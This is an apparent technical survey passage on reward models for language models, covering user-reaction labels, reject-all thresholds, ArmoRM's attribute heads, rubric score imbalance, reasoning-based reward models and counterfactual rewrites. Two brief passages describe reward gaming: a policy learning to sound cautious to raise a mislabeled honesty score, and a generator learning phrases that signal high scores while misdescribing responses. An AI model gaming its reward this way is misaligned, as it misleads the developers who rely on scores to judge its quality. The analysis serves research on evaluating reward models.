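The researchers collected new labels for role-play, a new kind of task. Six experts labeled about 31,000 examples and were instructed to look for relevant, credible and interesting responses, so an 8 for role-play reflects different criteria from an 8 for a math answer. The test had 500 questions with five to ten responses each. The best model's top-scoring response was good for 56 percent of the questions and bad for 41 percent, whereas a random pick would have been bad 69 percent of the time. Some questions may have had no good response. A score threshold could identify these cases, but the researchers didn't test whether one chosen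 on general data would work for role-play.

### Labels from users' reactions

Developers can also get labels from what users write after reading a response. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. If a user replies "I asked for Python, not C++", the response before that message probably deserves a low label. A language model sorted the follow-up messages into explicit rejection, correction of an error, unclear, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The researchers dropped the unclear cases and numbered the other categories from 1 to 4, leaving about 186,000 labeled responses.

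The reward model answers three yes-or-no questions about each response, namely whether its label $q$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss adds up the penalties for the three answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \begin{cases} \log P(q > k \mid x,y) & \text{if } q > k \\ \log\big(1 - P(q > k \mid x,y)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score is the expected label:

$$r(x,y) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(q > k \mid x,y)$$

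Suppose the three probabilities for a career answer are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The answer's score is then 2.7. If the user reacted with positive engagement (label 3), the loss is 0.84.

A score of 2.7 predicts the average reaction among users who react clearly, and most users don't. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 percent were neutral, 17 percent negative and only 1 percent positive. To find more positive examples, Peng and colleagues counted interested follow-up questions as positive. They also relabeled about 12,310 unclear messages as positive because a similar message nearby in the conversation was positive. By their figures, about three in ten labels in the final dataset are positive, compared with one in eighteen of the clear reactions in the first sample. Counting more reactions as positive generally raises scores, so the meaning of a threshold depends on how the developers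 sorted the messages.

When a message was unclear, the instructions allowed the labeling model to judge the response and mark it as positive or negative. Some labels therefore record the model's judgment rather than a user's reaction.

Users also dislike some responses for reasons other than quality, such as when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels of this kind, about 0.3 percent of the dataset. With the corrections, their 4-billion-parameter model preferred the refusal in 90 percent of test pairs where refusing was right, compared with 29 percent without them. But the corrections also lowered its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful answer, from 97 to 72 percent. Correcting a few hundred labels can evidently change how a reward model scores a whole class of responses, and so which of those responses would pass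 a threshold.

Peng and colleagues report a calibration error of 2.76 percent, compared with 8.81 percent for ArmoRM. These figures describe score gaps, not score levels. They converted the gap between two responses into a probability with the formula

$$\sigma(a \cdot \text{gap} + b)$$

and fitted $a$ and $b$ on half of a benchmark before measuring the error on the other half. The low error doesn't show what a score of 3 means, and developers can apply the same correction to a Bradley-Terry model.

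Another of their experiments does compare scores across prompts. It used 948 responses from conversations held out of training, each with a positive or negative user reaction, and measured how often a response with a positive reaction scored higher than one with a negative reaction. WildReward did clearly better than the comparison-trained models, which is direct evidence that its scores are more comparable between prompts, at least for this kind of conversation. The test data came from the same source as the training data and went through a similar labeling process, and two of the researchers removed negative reactions they considered a matter of taste. Adding a point to every score also wouldn't change the result, so the experiment doesn't show whether a particular threshold would keep its meaning.

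### An option to reject every response

None of these labels directly records whether a response is good enough to use. To collect that judgment, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) proposes showing annotators one or more responses and having them either choose the best or reject them all. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference already had a similar option, "Neither response is valid", but Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left those cases out of training.

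Rho and Lee treat rejection as a competitor with a fixed score of 0. The probabilities of the possible choices are

$$P(\text{choose } y_i) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's actual choice. Suppose two career answers score 1 and −1. The model then predicts that 67 percent of annotators choose the first, 9 percent choose the second and 24 percent reject both. Adding 3 to both scores would leave the odds between the two answers unchanged, but the predicted share of rejections would fall to 2 percent. If 24 percent of annotators actually reject both, the loss rises. The rejections therefore fix the prompt offset.

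A score of 0 means that annotators are as likely to accept a response shown on its own as to reject it. At a score of 1, 73 percent would accept it. Rho and Lee assume that annotators expect more on some prompts than on others. A factual answer and a story that both score 1 therefore exceed what annotators expect on their prompts by the same margin, but they aren't necessarily equally good. This is useful for accepting or rejecting responses, because a threshold of 0 should mean "good enough" on any prompt.

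### From a score to a decision

A threshold of 0 is too lenient for best-of-n selection, because the highest of many scores is likely to contain a large positive error. If 99 percent of a language model's responses to a prompt score below 0, there is still a 15 percent chance that at least one of 16 responses scores above 0, and many of the responses above 0 may be bad ones that scored too high by chance.

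Rho and Lee raise the threshold with the number of responses to cancel this effect. They collect scores on hard prompts, where almost no response scores above 0. Let $F(t)$ be the share of these scores at or below $t$. The threshold $\tau_n$ for the best of $n$ responses is the solution to

$$F(\tau_n)^n = F(0)$$

The threshold rises with $n$ so that the best of $n$ responses to a hard prompt is as likely to fail as a single response with a threshold of 0. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.26 for 4 responses, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

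Suppose a developer uses these thresholds and generates 16 career answers, the best of which scores 0.5. On its own, that score means that 62 percent of annotators would accept the answer, and it would pass a threshold of 0. But the best of 16 must score above 0.60, so the developer rejects it and generates 16 more. The best of all 32 must score above 0.75, so the system accepts it if it scores 0.8, but declines to answer or passes the prompt to a person if it scores 0.7.

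Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. A small language model continued the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier stood in for human annotators, with positive text counting as acceptable. With a threshold of 0, the system accepted 104 bad responses when it generated one response per prompt and 210 when it chose the best of 32. With the raised thresholds, applied first to 16 responses and then to all 32, it accepted 63.

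| Outcome | Best of 32, threshold 0 | Raised thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Good response accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Bad response accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Bad response rejected | 177 | 336 |
| Good response rejected | 74 | 548 |

The counts add up to 2,000, although the paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts. The share of bad responses that passed fell from 54 to 16 percent, and the share of accepted responses that were bad fell from 12 to 6 percent. But 474 more good responses were rejected, about three for every additional bad response kept out. The thresholds were demanding because 0.75 was close to 1, the upper limit on true scores in this experiment. The trade might be worthwhile for a medical chatbot but probably isn't for a tool that drafts slogans.

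The thresholds also rest on very little data. Rho and Lee generated 150 responses per prompt and used a statistical test to decide which prompts were hard. With their settings, a prompt counted as hard only if at most one of its 150 responses scored above 0. Therefore, no more than about 2 in 10,000 of the collected scores could lie above the threshold for 32 responses, so a handful of unusual scores can move it. The test also relies on the reward model's own scores. If the model overrates many bad responses to a prompt, the prompt doesn't count as hard, although the system most needs a higher threshold for such prompts.

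The zero point depends on how developers collect the choices. Suppose half of annotators would reject a certain response. The same half would presumably reject both responses if shown two near-identical copies of it. But the formula treats the copies as two independent chances of acceptance, so it predicts 50 percent rejections only if each copy scores −0.69 instead of 0. Rho and Lee acknowledge that similar responses violate the model's assumptions but consider the approximation tolerable in their setting.

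They also warn against balancing the dataset. Suppose annotators reject every response in 60 percent of cases. If a developer resamples the data to lower this to 50 percent, every score rises by about 0.4. A response that only 40 percent of annotators would accept then scores 0 and appears borderline.

The experiment doesn't test whether a score of 0 means "good enough" on every prompt, which is the method's main promised benefit. The simulated annotators used the same standard throughout, so the reward model never had to learn that people expect better responses to some prompts than to others. All the prompts were film reviews, and the raised thresholds came from a single language model's responses to them. On a new kind of task, the reward model would have to estimate the standard people apply, and if its estimate is too low, bad responses will score above 0.

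## Splitting a score into named attributes and written reasons

A low score doesn't show what is wrong with a response. An answer to a career question may give vague advice or cite an invented statistic, and the score could be the same in both cases. Some reward models therefore score several named qualities separately, and others write an evaluation before they give a score. Both designs give a developer more to check. But a score labeled "truthfulness" may measure something else, and a written criticism may have had no effect on the score that follows.

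### ArmoRM's nineteen attribute scores

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM, one of the models in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's filtering tests. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model, kept its hidden states fixed, and replaced its single output with 19 attribute heads. Each head is a linear layer of the same form that returns its own score $r_i(x,y)$.

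ArmoRM's heads were fitted to ratings from eight datasets, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Five heads predict HelpSteer's ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Others cover qualities such as honesty, safety and code readability. ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads because people rated helpfulness in HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated it in UltraFeedback with different instructions.

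Most of the attribute scores turned out to rise with verbosity. To remove this bias, Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract part of the verbosity score from each attribute score:

$$r_i'(x,y) = r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)$$

Each attribute's score is adjusted by subtracting $\lambda_i$ times the verbosity score, with $\lambda_i$ chosen so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. If an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for verbosity, and $\lambda_i$ is 0.2, its adjusted helpfulness is $0.9 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The correction is the same for every prompt, so it also lowers the scores of long answers to questions that need them.

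A small network called the gate then sets the weights. It takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and returns 19 weights $g_i(x)$, which are never negative and add up to 1. A request that could lead to a dangerous answer should get a large weight on safety, and a math problem a small one. The reward score is the weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

Suppose the gate gives all its weight to three attributes for the career prompt, and two answers have these adjusted scores:

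| Attribute | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Truthfulness | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Coherence | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An ordinary reward model would return only the two equal totals. The attribute scores suggest that A has more useful advice but may contain a false claim, while B is accurate but less useful. On a medical question, the gate might give truthfulness a weight of 0.6 and each of the other attributes 0.2. An answer with A's attribute scores would then total 0.58, and one with B's would total 0.79.

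The gate depends only on the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt get the same weights. Their score gap therefore splits exactly into one contribution per attribute, equal to the attribute's weight times the difference between the two responses' scores on it. In the table, A gains 0.15 over B on helpfulness but loses 0.12 on truthfulness and 0.03 on coherence.

The total score is harder to interpret than the attribute scores because Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't constrain the offset shared by all responses to a prompt.

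ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. ArmoRM was also trained on additional ratings and comparisons, so the gain may not come from splitting the score. RewardBench tests only the total score, not whether each head measures the attribute it is named after.

### Whether the heads measure what their labels say

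Wrong labels would matter to anyone who trains on a single head. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes training language models on equal mixes of two ArmoRM attributes, such as honesty and safety, and measuring the results with ArmoRM's own heads. Those measurements can't reveal a wrong label. If the honesty head mostly responded to a cautious tone, the language model would learn to sound cautious and its honesty score would rise.

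An informal audit that was not peer-reviewed tested each head separately on pairs of responses. In each pair, the HelpSteer2 ratings differed by at least two points on one attribute and by at most one point on the other four. The head for that attribute gave the higher-rated response a higher score in 95 percent of verbosity pairs and 86 percent of complexity pairs, though there were only 35 complexity pairs. For helpfulness, correctness and coherence, it did so in only 65 to 67 percent of pairs. Some other heads did slightly better than the helpfulness head on the helpfulness pairs, at up to 72 percent, but with 200 pairs that difference could be chance.

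The results were much worse on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators chose either the more helpful or the less harmful response. The helpfulness head agreed with the annotators 43 percent of the time, and only one of the 19 heads reached 65 percent. The less harmful response is often a refusal, which a good helpfulness head should score lower, so the low agreement doesn't show that the labels are wrong. The audit took the first 800 pairs, so it's unclear how many were judged on helpfulness.

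A more serious flaw is that the audit reports results for heads called "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which is among the 19 attributes that Wang, Xiong and colleagues list. The audit must therefore have mislabeled at least some heads, which makes its results for safety and honesty unreliable too. The five HelpSteer attributes come first in the published list, so the audit is more likely to have labeled them correctly. Even for those, the test is fairly easy, because HelpSteer2 rates the same five attributes as the dataset ArmoRM's heads were trained on.

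The audit shows at most that the verbosity head measures verbosity. The helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.94 on the HH-RLHF responses. That correlation may be accurate, since correct answers are usually more helpful, but it means a developer can't treat the two scores as separate evidence.

Jiang and colleagues object that attribute scores don't explain why the model assigned them. Even if the truthfulness label is correct, a score of 0.5 for answer A could result from an invented statistic, a confident tone or an unusual topic. Each head has the same form as an ordinary reward model, so it is just as hard to explain. Finding the cause takes other methods, such as rewriting the answer one attribute at a time or tracing the score through the model's layers. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) does this tracing for ArmoRM.

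### When combining criteria changes the ranking

An attribute's contribution to the score gap between two responses is its weight times the difference in its scores, so a weight of 0.5 doesn't mean that the attribute accounts for half the gap. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.5 but differs by only 0.02 between two responses, while safety has a weight of 0.1 and differs by 0.4. Helpfulness then contributes 0.01 to the gap and safety contributes 0.04.

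*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. A language model judges the response on each criterion, answering yes or no. The score for a criterion is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no", and the reward is the average score over all $K$ criteria. The correct ranking puts responses that meet more criteria higher.

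For each criterion $k$, Fan and colleagues define the gain $\Delta_k$ as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion that is easy to check, such as "lists five ideas", might have a gain of 30. Two vaguer ones, such as "suits the reader's situation" and "avoids clichés", might each have a gain of 6. If answer A meets only the two vague criteria and answer B only the easy one, A should rank higher. But if every score is exactly average for its case, the difference in their rewards is

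$$R_A - R_B = \frac{6 + 6 - 30}{3} = -6$$

and B wins. Fan and colleagues split any such difference into three parts:

$$R_A - R_B = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_A - S_B)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{Ak} - Y_{Bk})}_{\text{unequal gains}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{Ak} - \varepsilon_{Bk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

Here $Y_{Ak}$ is 1 if A meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, $S_A$ is the number of criteria A meets, $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain, and $\varepsilon_{Ak}$ is how far a score lies from the average for its case. In the example, the base signal is 4.7, the unequal gains contribute −10.7 and the residual is zero.

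The obvious remedy is to rescale each criterion's scores so that responses that meet it average 1 and those that don't average 0. Fan and colleagues did this using the correct labels, which a developer normally wouldn't have. They then measured how often the rewards put a whole group of responses in the correct order. The judge was Mistral-7B, a small language model.

| Score for each criterion | PointRubric, before → after | RubricHub-6, before → after |
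|---|---|---|
| Log probability difference | 75.3% → 70.3% | 14.9% → 12.4% |
| Probability of "yes" | 74.6% → 71.7% | 13.5% → 12.6% |
| Yes or no only | 31.4% → 30.7% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

Equalizing the gains made the ranking worse for both kinds of continuous score. Rescaling also divides the residuals by the gain. In the example, an error of 6 on a vague criterion becomes an error of 1, as large as the difference between meeting the criterion and not meeting it, while the same error on the easy criterion becomes 0.2. Unequal gains can also help when the better response meets the criteria with high gains. Before rescaling, the judge's scores ordered 99.0 percent of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favored the better response and 86.4 percent when they favored the worse one.

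Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any criterion can contribute. For each prompt, they divide all the scores into a low and a high cluster, take the median of each, and move any score outside the range between the medians to the nearer median. If the medians are 10 points apart, the easy criterion can give B a lead of at most 10. If the scores on the vague criteria already lie between the medians, A wins by (6 + 6 − 10) / 3, or about 0.7.

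With Mistral-7B as the judge, clipping the scores raised the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.3 to 77.2 percent on PointRubric and from 14.9 to 16.1 percent on RubricHub-6. Switching to a 27-billion-parameter judge helped much more, raising the shares to 84.9 and 37.0 percent without clipping. Clipping had a larger effect in reinforcement learning, which was tested on WritingBench, a writing test that another model grades from 10 to 100. The average result over three training runs rose from 43.3 before training to 52.2 with clipped scores and 45.8 with unclipped scores.

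These rankings treat every criterion as equally important, and the labels for RubricHub-6 came from model-based review. So they test whether a reward counts criteria correctly, not whether people prefer the response that meets more of them. When Fan and colleagues used the importance weights that come with PointRubric, accuracy fell in four of ten settings and stayed the same in two. Weights learned from labeled data raised accuracy in nine of the ten. ArmoRM's gate also learns its weights from data. Because these weights can compensate for heads whose scores vary too much or too little, they don't reliably show which qualities matter most.

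### Writing an evaluation before scoring

A reward model can also explain a score in words. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained language models that keep their word-prediction layer and write the score as text. The input contains the task, a rubric and one or two responses. The model writes a long reasoning trace, then the score and a brief explanation. Depending on the task, the score is a grade from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses, or a true-or-false judgment. A developer can supply a new rubric without retraining the model, whereas ArmoRM's attributes are fixed.

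To create training data, Anugraha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, write reasoning traces and scores for 20,000 examples. They dropped the examples where the model's score differed from the known label, which left about 14,000. A trace with bad reasoning can still pass this filter if it ends in the right score.

The 14-billion-parameter model scored 84.0 percent on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors and misleading style, and 89.6 percent on RewardBench. The language model it started from already scored 81.5 and 88.7 percent when prompted to judge, so the training added little. Both benchmarks test choices between responses, not grades for single responses. On news summaries, the model's grades had a rank correlation with human ratings (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) of only 0.33 for coherence and 0.37 for relevance.

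*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines written reasoning with an ordinary numerical score. Its system, LatentRM, has two models. The first, a generator, takes the prompt and all the candidate responses, writes its own rubric, evaluates each response and gives each a written score from 0 to 10. The second starts as a copy of the generator with a single-output layer, and processes the prompt, the responses and the generator's text. It computes each response's reward score from the hidden state just before the corresponding written score, so it can use the evaluation but not that written score.

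The second model learns from correct rankings with the Plackett–Luce model. The generator's reinforcement learning reward is the log probability that the second model assigns to the correct ranking. Suppose one trace leads to a probability of 0.82 and another to 0.50. The log probabilities are −0.20 and −0.69, which average −0.45. Training makes the first trace more likely because its reward is above the average, and the second less likely because its reward is below it.

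Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with three alternatives that started from the same 4-billion-parameter language model and were trained on the same data. One, the multitask version, has the same two parts as LatentRM but rewards the generator for getting the written scores in the right order.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | Answers checked for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, no text | 75.7% | 65.8% |
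| Written scores only | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Multitask version | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 82.8% | 72.1% |

Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences between the last two rows may be due to chance. The advantage over the ordinary reward model is much larger, but reasoning may not account for all of it, because LatentRM processes the candidate responses together while the ordinary model scores each one alone. A response's LatentRM score may therefore change when the other candidates change. LatentRM is also trained only on rankings, so its scores are no better suited to a fixed threshold than Bradley-Terry scores.

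### Whether the written reasons determine the score

An evaluation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the score. Writing the evaluation before the score makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. The model still has access to the response, so it could base the score on the response's length and write a plausible criticism that has no effect on the score.

Anugraha and colleagues retrained their model without reasoning traces, and its accuracy fell from 83.5 to 71.2 percent on RM-Bench and from 90.2 to 82.6 percent on RewardBench. When they retrained it without the brief explanations, accuracy fell only to 83.1 percent on RM-Bench and stayed at 90.2 percent on RewardBench. The traces help the model score more accurately, while the brief explanations, which a busy developer is most likely to read, contribute almost nothing to accuracy. But the drop without traces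 doesn't show that the particular reasons in a trace decided the score. Anugraha and colleagues also had people check DeepSeek-R1's traces for factual accuracy and logic, which tests whether the reasons are sound, not whether the score depends on them.

Lee and colleagues found that when the generator's written scores ranked the worst response above the best, LatentRM's numerical scores often still ranked the two correctly. The multitask version's numerical scores did so much less often. LatentRM's numerical scores are therefore not just copies of the written ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that LatentRM uses the reasoning as evidence, but its second model also processes the responses, so it may be correcting the mistake directly from them.

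LatentRM rewards the generator more when its text helps the second model, so training encourages text that affects the score. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person would find the text accurate, so a phrase could come to signal a high score even if it misdescribes the response.

A direct test of whether the written evaluation influences the score would change the evaluation and leave the response alone. For example, if the evaluation says that a salary figure in a career answer has no source, a developer could change it to say that the figure comes from a reliable source, then recompute the score. If the score stayed the same, that would suggest the criticism had little influence. Anugraha and colleagues retrained without the written evaluation, and Lee and colleagues' comparison left it unaltered, so neither answers this question. The test also needs a control in which the developer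 rewords the criticism without changing its meaning, because any edit might shift the score a little.

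## Explaining a score by rewriting the response

A developer can test whether a feature of a response affects its score by changing that feature and scoring the response again. If a career answer loses two points when the developer deletes the source for its salary figure, the source affected the score, even if a written evaluation lists other reasons. The edited version is called a counterfactual rewrite. The test works with any reward model that returns scores, even one whose internals are secret. Changing only one feature is hard, because language models usually do the rewriting and often also fix typos or add information, which can change the score too.

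### Why rewriting explains comparisons

Most methods for explaining a model's output assume that the output means something by itself, such as the probability that an email is spam. A reward score has no clear meaning outside a comparison, so Jiang and colleagues explain comparisons instead. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, and a developer can ask what would have to change for the other response to score higher.

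The original and the rewrite answer the same prompt, so the prompt offset doesn't affect the difference between their scores. For the same reason, rewriting can't show how much of a score of 1.8 comes from the offset.

### Counterfactuals and semifactuals

Suppose a reward model scores response $y_+$ above response $y_-$. Jiang and colleagues call a rewrite of either one a counterfactual if it reverses this preference, which happens when

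$$r(x, y_+') < r(x, y_-) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r(x, y_-') > r(x, y_+)$$

Here $y_+'$ is a rewrite of the higher-scoring response and $y_-'$ is a rewrite of the lower-scoring one. A rewrite that does not change the preference is called a semifactual.

In one of their examples, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. One response is "Revise bonding types and practise with a friend," and the other suggests maybe reading a book. Suppose the reward model scores them 3 and 1. Replacing "bonding types" with "some things" makes the first response vaguer. If its score falls to 2, it still beats the other response, so the rewrite is a semifactual. Replacing "practise with" with "copy from" makes the original response recommend cheating. If its score falls to 0.5, the reward model now prefers the vague suggestion to read a book, so the rewrite is a counterfactual.

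To produce such rewrites systematically, Jiang and colleagues use a list of 15 attributes, including correctness, clarity, harmlessness, verbosity and whether the response avoids answering. These attributes are only instructions for rewriting, unlike ArmoRM's attribute heads, which are outputs of the reward model. For each attribute, the method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o picks out the words in both responses that bear on the attribute.
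2. It rewrites the higher-scoring response to be worse on the attribute and the lower-scoring one to be better, changing mainly those words.
3. The reward model scores the rewrites.
4. The developer sorts them into counterfactuals and semifactuals.

Each comparison therefore gets 30 rewrites, 15 for each response. Jiang and colleagues checked how often at least one rewrite reverses the preference, using 150 comparisons from each of three preference datasets. As a baseline, they had GPT-4o make 15 random edits to each response. The table gives the share of comparisons in which rewriting the higher-scoring response reversed the preference at least once, the share in which rewriting the lower-scoring response did, and the share in which both did.

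| Dataset | Rewrites | Higher-scoring | Lower-scoring | Each of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | by attribute | 76% | 85% | 69% |
| | random | 64% | 38% | 22% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | by attribute | 81% | 98% | 80% |
| | random | 84% | 23% | 21% |
| HelpSteer2 | by attribute | 83% | 39% | 33% |
| | random | 86% | 5% | 4% |

Nearly all of the attribute method's advantage over random edits comes from rewriting the lower-scoring response. Random edits can easily spoil a good response but rarely improve a bad one enough to outscore the other response, whereas the attribute method includes an instruction to improve the response. The comparison therefore shows that the instruction works, which is useful but unsurprising.

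HelpSteer2 was harder for two likely reasons. Jiang and colleagues used only pairs in which one response had higher human ratings on all five attributes, so the two scores were usually far apart. The responses are also much longer than those in HH-RLHF, so editing a few words changes a smaller share of the text. When no rewrite reverses a preference, a developer still learns that none of the 15 changes was enough by itself.

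### Preference flip rates

A single comparison may be unusual, so Jiang and colleagues also calculate a preference flip rate for each attribute. This is the share of comparisons in which the rewrite for that attribute reverses the preference. If making the higher-scoring response less clear reverses the preference in 30 of 200 comparisons, the flip rate for clarity is 15 percent. They calculate separate rates for the higher-scoring and lower-scoring responses, because making the first worse is a different test from improving the second.

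They sampled 500 comparisons from each dataset, kept those on which three reward models agreed, and gave all three models the same rewrites. On the harmlessness data, when GPT-4o made the preferred responses worse, one model's preferences flipped most often for rewrites that affected harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity and neutrality. Its ranking of the 15 attributes correlated only weakly with the other two models' rankings (Kendall's tau of 0.16 and 0.10), while theirs correlated at 0.68 with each other. Only this model had been trained on the harmlessness data, so the researchers had independent reason to expect the difference. That the method found it is some evidence that flip rates reflect what a model has learned.

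Unlike average changes in score, flip rates don't depend on the scale of a model's scores, so a developer can use them to compare two reward models whose scores have very different ranges. However, they do depend on how far apart the original responses' scores are. A rewrite that lowers the higher score by 1 point reverses a gap of 0.5 but not a gap of 3. A model that separates the original responses widely can therefore have lower flip rates than another model that is just as sensitive to each attribute.

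A low flip rate can also hide a mistake. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that semifactuals include rewrites that move the score the wrong way. In one comparison, a user asks about betting on dog fights, and the model trained on harmlessness data rightly prefers a response that avoids answering directly. But this response's score went up when GPT-4o made it disrespectful toward the user, and also when GPT-4o added incorrect information. Both rewrites count as semifactuals because the preference stayed the same, so the flip rate doesn't distinguish them from rewrites that had no effect on the score. A developer should therefore also check how the score changed.

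The same rewrites can show that two models prefer the same response for different reasons. In one example, a user asked about the owner of a phone number, and the model trained on harmlessness data and an older version of it both preferred a response that kept private information private. The older model lost this preference when the response was made less appropriate, less assertive or less informative, among other changes. The newer one lost it only when the response was made less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the newer model has a more trustworthy basis for its choice. But they selected this example because it matched the models' overall flip rates, so it illustrates those rates and isn't independent evidence.

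All three reward models came from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project from 2022 and 2023. They have between 0.4 and 1.4 billion parameters, so their flip rates are weak evidence about current reward models. The reaction to disrespect does not seem limited to small models, though, since Jiang and colleagues also found it in two models with 8 billion parameters.

### When a rewrite changes too much

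These conclusions assume that a rewrite for clarity changes little besides clarity. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* that this assumption can fail badly. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then measured whether starting with a vowel affects a review's score, which it shouldn't. One of these reviews began "It wsa great to see" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected all the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the typos caused the whole difference.

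Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o changes the rewritten review back so that it starts with a vowel again. This third version begins "It was great to see", has no typos and scores −5.6. Let $y$ be the original, $y'$ the first rewrite and $y''$ the second. The two estimates of the effect are

$$\underbrace{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}_{\text{single rewrite}} = -7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$$

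$$\underbrace{r(x,y'') - r(x,y')}_{\text{double rewrite}} = -5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$$

The double rewrite works because it compares two texts that GPT-4o has written. Suppose the score is the sum of a part $a$ that depends on the attribute and a part $b$ that depends on everything GPT-4o may change by accident. Then

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = (a_1 - a_0) + (b - b')$$

$$r(x,y'') - r(x,y') = (a_1 - a_0) + (b'' - b')$$

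where $a_1$ is the value with the attribute and $a_0$ the value without it. In the single rewrite, $b$ belongs to a text with typos and $b'$ to a corrected one, so their difference distorts the result. In the double rewrite, both texts are corrected. If GPT-4o's accidental changes vary from one rewrite to the next, $b''$ and $b'$ differ for a given response but cancel on average over many responses. The method therefore estimates an average effect and can't guarantee a correct explanation of one comparison.

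Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This would fail if GPT-4o corrected typos when it made a text more formal but added some when it made a text more casual. The second is that the score is the sum of its two parts, which would fail if a typo lowered the score more in a formal answer than in a casual one.

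In the vowel experiment, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The correction made less difference when they measured how length affects a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. Length should have no effect there, and both estimates were close to zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted as they made long reviews more likely to be positive.

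The double rewrite can also go wrong, especially when a response doesn't clearly have or lack the attribute. One of the paper's sample responses recommends bouillabaisse as a great example of a seafood soup, but the dataset labels it as negative, so it was rewritten to be more positive and then negative again. ArmoRM scored the original at 0.100 and the positive rewrite at 0.102, so the single-rewrite estimate is close to zero. In the second rewrite, GPT-4o called the soup "a disappointing example", and the score fell to 0.051. The double-rewrite estimate is the difference between the two rewrites, also 0.051, but it compares praise with a criticism that the original never made. Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples of the rewrites and using only datasets in which the attribute is well defined.

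For several reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, comparing the average scores of longer and shorter responses suggested a much larger effect of length than double rewrites did. Longer responses in a dataset often differ in other ways, and the simple comparison includes the effects of those differences in the effect of length.

The correction is also cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60 at 2024 prices. Jiang and colleagues' flip rates come from single rewrites, so some may be too high or too low. For example, if GPT-4o tidies up lower-scoring responses whenever it edits them, their scores may rise for every attribute on the list.

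### Training a model to write explanations

A fixed list of attributes can miss features that affect a reward model's scores. A developer might test "clarity" without finding out that the model gives higher scores to responses with numbered steps. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to read a prompt and two scored responses, then write its own description of the behaviors that may have raised the higher score. One description might be "Restates the original equation before solving it."

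They test each explanation with two rewrites. One adds or strengthens the behavior the explanation names in the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score. The other removes or weakens that behavior in the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. An explanation passes only if both scores move in the expected direction.

Testing in both directions guards against some of the unintended changes that the double rewrite corrects. If the rewriting model always fixes typos, both scores tend to rise, so an explanation with no real effect may pass the first test but will usually fail the second. But the two tests can't separate a behavior from changes that naturally come with it. For example, the lower-scoring response to a prompt about why cattle can fly gives a muddled account that mentions wings. The rewriting model made it more direct by adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at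 the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The new sentence also makes the answer clearly correct, so the rise could come from either the directness or the correctness.

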